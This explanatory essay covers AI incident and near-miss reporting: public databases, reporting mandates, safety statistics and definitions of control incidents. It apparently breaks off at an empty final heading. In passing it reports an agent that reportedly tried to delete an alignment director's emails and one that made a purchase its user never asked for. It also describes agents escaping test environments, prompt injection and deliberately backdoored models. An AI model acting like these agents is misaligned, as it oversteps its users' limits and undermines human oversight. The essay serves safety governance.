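# Reporting AI incidents and near misses, from model developers to application builders and professional users

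## The AI supply chain and the existing records of AI failures

AI incident reporting means telling someone outside an event, such as a regulator, a company that supplied part of the system, or a public archive, that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have reported their failures for decades, and most writers on AI governance want the same for AI. AI reporting is still patchy. A few governments have passed reporting laws since 2023, and a few organisations keep public lists of AI failures, compiled mostly from the news.

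### From the model to the patient

In an invented case, a hospital pharmacy uses an AI assistant that reads a doctor's order and the patient's record and proposes a dose for the pharmacist to approve. One patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. People with this disease take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The assistant proposes the right number of milligrams, but daily instead of weekly. The pharmacist corrects the mistake, so the patient is not harmed, and nobody outside the pharmacy hears about it.

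Several parties contributed to that suggestion. A model developer trained the foundation model, a general model that other firms rent and build on. A second company trained it further on medical text, which may have changed its behaviour in ways the first company never tested. An application developer bought access to the modified model and built the assistant around it, writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the hospital's records and designing the screen. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. The pharmacist is the professional end user. The patient is the affected person, and may not know that software was involved in the prescription. "Upstream" means towards the model developer, and "downstream" means towards the patient.

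These layers matter for reporting because each party knows something different about the failure. The pharmacist knows the dose was wrong but not why. The link to the hospital's records may have dropped the word "weekly", a fault the application developer could find in its logs. Alternatively, the extra medical training may have introduced the error, or the foundation model may have been prone to it from the start. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that signs of trouble are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, and that none of them can see all the signs. Automated monitoring can't be relied on to fill the gap either. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

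Information about harm is scattered across many parties in other industries too. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare AI with agricultural pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies all contribute information about a chemical's effects on people. They expect AI's distribution chains to be at least as complicated.

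An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, as when the patient takes methotrexate every day and falls ill. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it, as when the pharmacist catches the error. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident, whether or not any event has occurred, such as software that drops "weekly" from every order in which it is abbreviated. Some definitions, including Wei and Heim's, count near misses as incidents and others do not, so totals from different records rarely measure the same thing.

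### Where a report can go

Reporting systems come in three broad kinds. A public database collects accounts of failures from anyone or from published sources, and puts them online. A mandatory system requires a named party to notify an authority when an event meets a legal condition called the trigger. A confidential voluntary channel leaves reporting optional and protects the identity of anyone who reports.

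In *AI Incidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) divide reporting a little differently, into mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and want all three to operate within one framework. They classify reports by who makes them and whether they are required to. Confidential reporting also deserves its own category, because a pharmacist who fears blame may not use a voluntary form that has a box for their name.

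Wei and Heim found four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The duties vary a good deal. China's mandate covers illegal content, while California's applies to developers of the most advanced models and doesn't apply to hospitals. The standard example of a confidential channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator handed it to NASA, which has no power over airlines, so pilots had less reason to fear reporting. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI. For now, anyone who wants to know how AI fails in use therefore depends heavily on the public databases.

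### How the public databases are made

In a 2021 paper, Sean McGregor described the AI Incident Database, which he modeled on aviation's accident records. He hoped that engineers, product managers and risk officers would look up earlier failures and avoid repeating them, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Anyone can submit a published account of an incident, usually a news article. Editors review it and attach it to a numbered record of the event, so one record may include dozens of articles.

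The current admission rules are those of Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They ask editors five questions:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Can the editor identify an AI system in it?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

Forecasts and general criticism fail the test, as do routine outages and errors that never leave the laboratory.

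How the pharmacy case is classified depends on the fourth question. For Atherton and McGregor, near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and an outside factor, independent of the system, that prevented it. It is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The pharmacist's intervention could be classified either way. A human intervened and might easily not have, but the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, and checking doses is the pharmacist's job. The guide also treats an invented legal citation as an incident if it reaches a court, but normally as just a product error if somebody catches it in a private draft. By that analogy, the methotrexate order would be excluded, although the guide does not settle the point.

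Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. By mid-November 2026, the database's home page showed an incident numbered 1828. That number is only a rough guide to the total, since editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses software to select entries for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor starts from a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 of those events a day involve AI. A small language model removes the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each event's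 articles in the same way and gives the event the most common label. The page gives two figures for the number of entries this produces per day, about 10 and 30.

In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, over ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. This does not mean ten times as many failures. That week's hazards included a speech by the head of MI6 about catastrophic risks and Tesla's announcement of plans for worldwide autonomous driving. A single fall in the price of Bitcoin appeared twice, under two headlines. The monitor's software also labelled as an incident a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police had stopped before the victim lost any money. The OECD defines an incident by actual harm, so by its definitions this looks like a hazard. One week's entries are not a representative sample,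 but they are enough to show that the total measures news coverage of AI trouble, broadly understood.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is an independent project that also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It covers more than harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, point to entries on Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and on OpenAI collecting YouTube material to train GPT-4. Whether these count as incidents depends on the definition. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657. The repository's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires that the event "becomes public", which is enough to exclude the pharmacist's catch.

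The fourth record, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, and type of risk at two levels of detail. It collects no reports of its own, so it has the same gaps in coverage as the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check on this sorting, in which two expert reviewers read the reports on ten incidents. They agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project team gives incomplete incident reports as one likely reason, a problem that better software will not fix.

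### What the news leaves out

A failure enters the AI Incident Database only after somebody notices it and tells people outside the organisation, somebody publishes an account, and somebody finds that account and submits it. Publication usually depends on a journalist thinking the failure worth a story. Events that hurt people have some chance of passing each step, because victims complain, lawyers sue and reporters follow lawsuits. The methotrexate order stops at the first step, because the pharmacist who noticed it had no particular reason to tell anyone.

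Failures that did little or no damage do enter the database when the public can see them or when they make a good story. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident numbers that the database added between May and July 2026. The incidents include a robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, and an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta, whose job concerns keeping AI under control. The batch's entry from the operating theatre, by contrast, concerns a navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. When hospital staff catch an error before it does harm, the public doesn't see it and no injured patient can sue over it.

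Nobody knows what share of harmless failures goes unrecorded, because unreported failures can't be counted. The argument that most go unrecorded rests on how the records are made and on the visible bias in their contents. Richards and colleagues note that the press favours surprising and controversial events, that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, and that the articles are almost all in English. Agarwal and Nene found that the seven most active submitters, one of them a catch-all for anonymous contributions, accounted for more than 70% of incidents.

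Atherton says the summer 2026 batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because manipulated election videos there caught his attention and he worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to use such clusters to judge how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to any chart of rising AI incidents. For the same reason, a hospital could not use any of these records to learn how often its assistant gets a dose wrong. Someone would have to collect the near misses to find that out, and in most safety work these far outnumber the harms.

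### What the records are still good for

Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose. News articles rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same fault. The editors tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from the companies involved, and had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents by March 2025. Richards and colleagues read the reports and found that five met the database's definition of a response. None seemed to have come directly from a developer or deployer, and the five contained little beyond a promise to improve. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, the chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release.

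As a counterexample, they cite the researcher Carl Macrae, who drew twenty-four sources of risk from published accounts of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. He could do so because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, which almost never happens with the incidents in the database.

Richards and colleagues conclude that the records can show how people behave after a failure, including who answers for it, who demands an answer, and when nobody does either. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases where neither the developer nor the deployer was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a tagged response. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the articles recorded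 the actions of parents, the school, the police and legislators in enough detail to trace how the case contributed to proposals for new laws.

These percentages are based on only 48 incidents. In the deepfake cases, the tagged "responses" came from victims and politicians, so the comparison partly shows where there was an outcry and is weaker evidence of who took responsibility. Richards and colleagues also report a narrower finding that is more relevant to the pharmacy. They found no response from the model's developer in cases where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. When a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised, the maker's spokesperson pointed to another layer of the supply chain, saying that customers could tailor the tool to their own practice.

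### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

A system that caught the pharmacist's near miss would have to differ from the public databases in several ways. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams and pharmaceuticals, and described the design of a reporting system along seven dimensions, which we can use to list the differences.

| Dimension | Options | In the pharmacy case |
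|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Find out why "weekly" disappeared, or make someone answer for it |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Pharmacist to application developer, hospital to regulator, or both |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A wrong dose concerns safety; an outsider tampering with the assistant concerns security |
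| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm event | Report the faulty software, the caught dose, or only a poisoned patient |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether the hospital may stay silent |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether managers learn which pharmacist reported |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warn other hospitals, publish the case, inspect the developer or penalise it |

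The choices constrain one another, and the first constrains the rest most. A system meant for learning needs people to volunteer their own mistakes, which they will hesitate to do if the recipient can fine them, yet a system meant for accountability needs a recipient with that power. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare for this reason, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build more than one system. In the industries they studied, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory power tend to run non-punitive ones meant for learning.

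The AI Incident Database is at the learning end of the first dimension. It is voluntary, open to anyone, and accepts some near misses, but the companies and agencies that hold the technical facts do not take part. Wei and Heim give an example of a database with such participation, an American directory of dam failures that draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Even so, eight of their nine industries do not rely on independent databases alone.

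## What near misses reveal that harms do not

A hospital that wants to know whether its prescribing assistant is getting worse could count the patients harmed by wrong doses, or the wrong doses that its pharmacists have corrected. It will usually find out sooner by counting corrections, because there are many more of them. This argument for collecting near misses holds up well because it depends only on their greater number. There is weaker evidence that near misses have the same causes as serious accidents, or that reducing one will reduce the other in proportion, though safety writers often make these assumptions.

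### Errors and escapes

Before the assistant can harm a patient, it has to propose a wrong dose, and then every safeguard between the screen and the patient has to fail. The harm rate is therefore the error rate multiplied by the chance that an error gets through, which we can call the escape rate:

harm rate = error rate × escape rate

Suppose the pharmacist is the only safeguard and misses 1% of wrong doses, and each missed dose harms a patient. The old version of the model gets 0.2% of prescriptions wrong. The developer then releases a new version that gets 0.6% wrong. These figures are invented, but they show what a hospital could expect to see over 10,000 prescriptions.

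| | Expected errors | Expected corrections | Expected harms | Chance of seeing no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 82% |
| New version | 60 | 59.4 | 0.6 | 55% |

Although the new version is three times as dangerous, a hospital that counts only harms has about a 55% chance of seeing none over 10,000 prescriptions. (When the expected number of rare, independent events is 0.6, the chance of getting none is e^−0.6, or about 0.55.) Even one poisoned patient would be weak evidence that the new version is worse, since the old version would harm at least one patient in 18% of such periods. Counting errors would separate the two versions much more reliably. In 95% of periods, the old version would make between about 11 and 29 errors, and the new version between about 45 and 75. The hospital could notice the difference after only 2,000 prescriptions, when twelve corrections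 instead of the usual four would already be hard to attribute to chance.

To estimate how often the pharmacist misses an error, the hospital needs to know about the errors that the pharmacist missed as well as the ones the pharmacist corrected. Some of the missed errors are near misses too. If a nurse questions the methotrexate at the bedside, or the patient knows that she takes her tablets only on Mondays, the error has got past the pharmacist without hurting anyone. Dividing the number of such cases by the number of known errors gives an estimate of the miss rate. At a miss rate of 1%, though, 60 errors will typically yield one such case or none. A single hospital would need years to get a decent estimate, unless it pooled its cases with those of other users or tested its pharmacists on wrong doses planted in a practice queue.

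If the same errors fool several safeguards in a row, multiplying the safeguards' average miss rates together makes the system look safer than it is. A mistaken daily dose that looks plausible enough to get past the pharmacist will probably look plausible to the nurse as well.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Imagine that the hospital has used the new version for 10,000 prescriptions and harmed nobody. It would like to know how high the true harm rate could still be. If the rate is p and the prescriptions are independent of one another, the chance of n in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies

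(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. After no events in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula when n is above 30.

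For the hospital, 3/n comes to 0.03%, or three harms per 10,000 prescriptions. In the example, the new version's true rate is 0.006% and the old version's is lower still. Both are far below that limit, so the clean record doesn't distinguish between them. To show by a clean record alone that the harm rate is below 0.006%, the hospital would need 50,000 prescriptions without harm. Even the old version, whose true rate is below 0.006%, would have only a 37% chance of producing such a record.

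Near misses do little to lower this limit. Suppose the pharmacist caught all 60 of the new version's errors. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the escape rate at 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying 5% by the observed error rate of 0.6% gives 0.03%, the same limit the hospital had before it looked at the near misses. The corrections reveal that the error rate has tripled, which is very useful, but they can't show that the pharmacist will keep catching the errors. Using an upper limit for the error rate as well would make the result even higher. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when several rule-of-three estimates are combined.

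The assumption of independence also matters. A fault that drops the word "weekly" affects prescriptions for methotrexate but not for most antibiotics. If only three of the 10,000 prescriptions were for weekly drugs, the hospital has a sample of three for that fault. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including prior knowledge in the calculation when the count is zero. Here that might be the old version's record, or other hospitals' experience with the same assistant.

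### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents are warnings of large ones owes much to H. W. Heinrich, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn these proportions as a triangle ever since, and other researchers later produced their own. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes one by Bird, who studied 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 incidents without visible damage, 30 with property damage and ten minor injuries for every serious injury.

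In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) calls on safety professionals to stop using the 300-29-1 ratio. Nobody has found the original data, so it can't be checked. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Those editions also describe the 330 accidents differently. In the 1931 edition, the accidents all had the same cause. Later they became accidents "of the same kind", and later still accidents of the same kind involving the same person. Heinrich never explained the changes or mentioned any new data. In the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, he said for the first time that the ratio came from a study of over 5,000 cases. Manuele points out that more than 4,500 of those would have to be accidents without injury, for which companies seldom kept files.

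The ratio also leads to absurd results for some kinds of accident. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. The worker would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt, by Heinrich's figures. Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or to the state as a "major injury", so people who put a death at the top of the triangle misread it.

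Preventing small accidents may not prevent large ones to the same extent. Manuele cites American workers' compensation claims, which became less frequent at every size between 1999 and 2003. But the fall in frequency was only about a third as large for claims between $10,000 and $50,000 as for claims under $2,000, and about a fifth as large for claims above $50,000.

The pharmacy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50 of the new version's 60 errors are absurd, such as a thousandfold overdose, and that the pharmacist misses one in a thousand of them. The other ten are plausible, such as a daily dose in place of a weekly one, and the pharmacist misses 5.5% of those. The average escape rate is still 1% and the expected number of harms is still 0.6, but the ten plausible errors account for 0.55 of it. Fixing all the absurd errors could meet a manager's target for near misses by reducing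 them by five sixths, but it would reduce harms by only about 8%.

Wright is more sympathetic to Heinrich, and thinks both sides of this dispute have confused how often accidents of each severity happen with what causes them. A ratio describes only the first, over some period, and it can change from year to year. The fifth edition of Heinrich's own book (1980) rejects the idea of shared causes, partly because American accident frequency had fallen by 80% over forty years while severity had fallen by only 72%. Wright finds this reason odd, since the two fell by similar amounts. The same edition has a better argument. Electricity accounted for 13% of fatal and permanently disabling accidents but a negligible share of temporary injuries, while handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary injuries but only 6% of fatal and permanently disabling ones. A factory that addressed its most common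 injuries first would therefore leave electrical hazards until last.

### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

The underlying idea, which safety researchers call the common-cause hypothesis, is that near misses and accidents arise in the same ways and differ mainly in how they end. Wright calls it an essential assumption behind near-miss reporting. That seems too strong for the counting argument, which requires only a count of errors of a given kind and a rough estimate of how many go uncaught. Wright's description is about right for the claim that investigating near misses will prevent accidents, because if the causes differ, a hospital could investigate every dosing error it corrected and still learn nothing about the one that kills a patient.

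Heinrich's evidence that major, minor and no-injury accidents share causes was a chart comparing the three, based on about 50,000 cases. He allowed one cause per accident and seems to have assigned all the causes himself. Later editions omitted the chart without explanation.

Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents from one UK rail company. Some had killed or injured people, some had caused damage, and some were near misses. They came from management's reports and from a confidential scheme that Wright had helped to develop for railway staff. Wright assigned the incidents 750 causes from a list of 21 factors and compared how often each factor appeared at the three levels of severity. Only three factors differed significantly: training, procedures and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation. Wright concluded that the results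 gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

Each factor appeared about 36 times on average, spread over three levels of severity, and with so few cases a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Finding no difference in 18 factors therefore does not show that they are the same across those levels. The sources also differed. Investigators in a formal inquiry into a death look for different things than interviewers talking to a driver who has volunteered a mistake, which could create differences in the recorded causes or hide them.

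*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents with near misses at one British company, and still described the hypothesis as controversial. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed a signal at danger, the railway term for running a red light, and found the same patterns of causes in the accidents and the near misses.

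The Dutch result is less surprising than the other. When a train passes a red signal, whether it hits anything depends largely on whether another train is in the way, which has little to do with why the driver missed the signal. The methotrexate order is similar, because the assistant makes the same mistake whether or not the pharmacist notices. By contrast, the figures on electricity and handling materials in the fifth edition of Heinrich's book compare different kinds of accident. The hypothesis therefore seems reasonable for a single kind of error that may or may not cause harm, but not for everything a hospital might file under "near miss" taken together.

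Even for a single kind of error, an investigator who reads only near-miss reports will learn a lot about why the assistant errs but little about why safeguards fail, because in every near miss either a safeguard worked or luck prevented the harm. For example, if wrong doses reach patients mainly on nights when one pharmacist is doing the work of three, most of the near misses will come from other nights.

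### Why a close call can feel like good news

Collecting near misses does no good if the people who read the reports conclude that nothing is wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions of the story, the manager's decisions led to success, a near miss or failure, and luck made the difference between the near miss and the failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one and quite differently from the one who failed, so they were crediting the manager for good luck.

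In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all the participants the same data on past failures, and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, which would explain how one can change without the other.

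A near miss is little reason to feel safer, even though nothing bad happened, because it is almost no evidence that the safeguard is good. It is decent evidence of a problem with the assistant. In the pharmacy example, the assistant is three times as likely to get a given prescription wrong under the new version as under the old, so an error triples the odds that it has the new version's error rate rather than the old one's. The pharmacist catching the error is some evidence of a good safeguard, but a pharmacist who catches 99% of errors is only slightly more likely to catch it than one who catches 95%. The catch therefore raises the odds that the pharmacist is the better of the two by a factor of only about 1.04.

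Experience does not seem to stop people from being reassured by near misses. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin of professional risk experts and the public. People who had a near miss with a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a separate study in which 142 pilots read stories about colleagues without instrument ratings who took off into questionable weather. The pilots judged the close calls much like the safe flights.

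The wording of a report may help prevent false reassurance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people were falsely reassured when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss and contrasts it with a "vulnerable" one, which people see as a disaster that almost happened. People given the vulnerable version are more likely to take precautions. For the pharmacy, "pharmacist corrected frequency, no harm" is accurate but probably a bad entry. A manager is less likely to be reassured by "patient nearly received seven times her weekly dose", which describes the same event.

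### When the counts mislead

A hospital normally counts only the near misses that somebody recognises and reports. Suppose pharmacists report 60% of the old version's 20 errors. The new version makes 60 errors, but the pharmacists have grown tired of the form and report only 20% of them. The hospital receives 12 reports in each period and sees no change, even though errors have tripled.

It is just as easy to mistake a rise in near-miss reports for a rise in danger. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* describes a *New York Times* finding that near misses in NASA's database of confidential aviation reports had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not say whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more. NASA's own projects give reason to suspect increased reporting in at least some cases. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*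 describes a study, co-written by the business professor Peter Madsen, which found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders put more emphasis on safety. A new safety campaign at the hospital could therefore make the assistant look worse.

Software could avoid some of these problems. If the assistant stores both the dose it proposed and the dose the pharmacist approved, the hospital can count every change and the total number of prescriptions without asking anyone to fill in a form. Some changes will reflect a pharmacist's preference rather than an error, so someone would have to review a sample. The log also would not identify errors that the pharmacist missed.

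That last gap is the more dangerous one. Suppose the hospital keeps the old version, and after a good year the pharmacists begin to trust it and miss 3% of its errors, up from 1%. Expected harms triple, as they did with the new version, but expected corrections fall from 19.8 to 19.4. The hospital would be unlikely to notice so small a change, and if it did, it would probably take it for an improvement. A falling count of near misses is good news only if the hospital has some other way to know that its pharmacists are still checking.

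Some disasters are not preceded by a useful series of near misses. Manuele, who has reviewed more than 1,700 investigation reports, says that many serious injuries are one-off events with complicated causes, and that the causes of rare catastrophes seldom appear in data on frequent accidents. He makes an exception for frequent accidents that involve a powerful source of energy, such as moving vehicles or live electrical equipment, because these may well be signs of something worse to come.

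Tinsley is more hopeful, writing that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. Both views could be right. Investigators who search the files after a disaster usually find something that looks like a warning, but that doesn't show how many similar warnings led to nothing, or whether anyone could have picked out the important one beforehand. For an AI system used in a hospital, a long list of corrected doses is good evidence about wrong doses but little help with kinds of failure the system has not yet shown. The hospital would have to look for those by testing.

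### Shrishak's proposal

Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued for AI near-miss reporting in 2023. Shrishak thinks that learning how somebody stopped a serious incident would help to avoid the next one, while cataloguing media reports of incidents does not prevent new ones. The proposal is to give developers, designers and deployers incentives to report near misses and share what they know. It uses aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting as a model, so AI would not need a system designed from scratch.

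The complaint about the media is sound, and Richards and colleagues make the same point, citing Shrishak. Practice in other industries also supports the general idea. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields formally monitor near misses to help detect trouble.

The prediction that near-miss reports would prevent AI incidents is harder to assess because it relies on the common-cause hypothesis. The railway studies moderately support that hypothesis, but railways are very unlike language models. Shrishak's interest in how people *prevented* an incident answers part of this problem well. A pharmacist's account of what made the methotrexate order look wrong could help other hospitals catch the same error, even if nobody finds out why the assistant made it.

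However, a voluntary system would not produce the error rates in the pharmacy example, because nobody would know what share of near misses people had reported, or out of how many prescriptions. It would collect explanations, and the hospital or the application developer would still have to calculate the rates from its own logs. Wei and Heim class Shrishak's proposal as a system for learning. They give a separate example of a system for accountability, a channel for citizens' reports that would let a regulator carry out audits.

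A more recent American proposal bases reporting requirements on severity. Its advocate, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but would make reporting voluntary for near misses and "operational failures". The article also mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price. This was clearly an operational failure, but it is less clear whether it was also a near miss, since the user paid for the eggs.

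## Deciding what counts as a reportable near miss

If the hospital tells its staff to report anything the assistant does that "could have caused harm", it will get either far too many reports or an arbitrary selection, because almost any wrong output can lead to a death if you imagine enough steps. For example, if the assistant misspells a drug's name in a note, a tired nurse could misread the note, pick out a drug with a similar name, and give it to a patient who is allergic to it, on a night when no doctor is nearby.

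The methotrexate order differs from the misspelling mainly in how many more things had to go wrong to cause harm. The order only had to get past the pharmacist, who misses 1% of errors, so it had a 1% chance of doing harm. The misspelling would do harm only if four more things went wrong. If each has a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, the misspelling has a one in 10,000 chance of doing harm.

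Nobody who fills in a report knows these probabilities, so definitions rely on words such as "plausibly", "readily" and "reasonably foreseeable", and two careful people can disagree about how they apply to the same event. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses among the field's open problems. The boundary between near misses and everyday errors is at least as hard to draw. If near misses are defined too broadly, pharmacists tire of the form and reviewers can't find the important cases, but if they are defined too narrowly, the hospital loses the warnings it wanted.

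### How existing definitions draw the line

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it directly or indirectly causes actual injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The caught methotrexate dose did no harm, so it is only a hazard, in the same category as a software fault that has not yet affected anyone.

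The AI Incident Database also accepts near harm, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Dixon and Frase, in their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use "AI incident" for both incidents and near misses. With one term for both, the pharmacist doesn't have to decide whether a caught error is an incident or a near miss, but still has to decide whether it counts as a near miss at all. Their report form would record the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the surrounding circumstances.

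In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance on agents, systems that can act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. The guidance is titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, where "super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. Under its definition, a control incident occurs when an agent's actions are both "significant" and "uninstructed", and undermine either the limits its operator has placed on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge of the agent. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

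These definitions change which event a near miss comes close to. Under the OECD and AI Incident Database definitions, that event is harm, while for the three agencies it is an agent crossing a boundary, whether or not anyone outside the organisation is affected. If an agent leaves its test environment and an engineer stops it before it does any damage, that could be near harm under the database's definition, but it is a full control incident under the guidance. If the agent tries to leave and fails, it is probably a control near-miss.

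An action is "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in material the agent reads, and actions by a model that somebody deliberately built to misbehave on a hidden signal. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends the distinction because the two kinds of event can produce similar headlines but are very different. An attack calls for better defences against outsiders, while an agent that oversteps its limits without being instructed to may need different training, clearer instructions or less access.

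Whoever discovers an event often can't tell whether the AI was following an instruction. If an agent emails patient records to a stranger, someone has to go through everything the agent read before ruling out a planted command. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its reporting criteria, partly because intent is rarely clear at the first assessment. It cites the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. AI companies could likewise report an event first and work out later whether anyone instructed the AI to do it.

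The word "significant" is also open to interpretation, because the agencies leave each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores. They list severity scoring as an area for future work. One of their examples of a control incident is an unauthorised financial transaction, which describes the agent that bought eggs when its user had asked only for the price. Most companies would not call that purchase significant, but one with a low threshold might, so totals from different companies will be hard to compare.

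NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The hospital is well outside that group, because its assistant proposes a dose and waits for approval. But in its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use super intelligence to adopt the practices. It also describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", although the guidance does not require such impacts. Someone who read only the press release might not count a case in which an agent escaped its limits but affected nobody outside the company.

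Three of the guidance's ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance provides channels for telling the three agencies about near misses as well as incidents. It also calls for the records a useful report needs, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of root causes. Organisations should give outsiders a way to send reports, so that a website owner who notices strange activity can tell the company whose agent is responsible.

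### Four questions for a workable trigger

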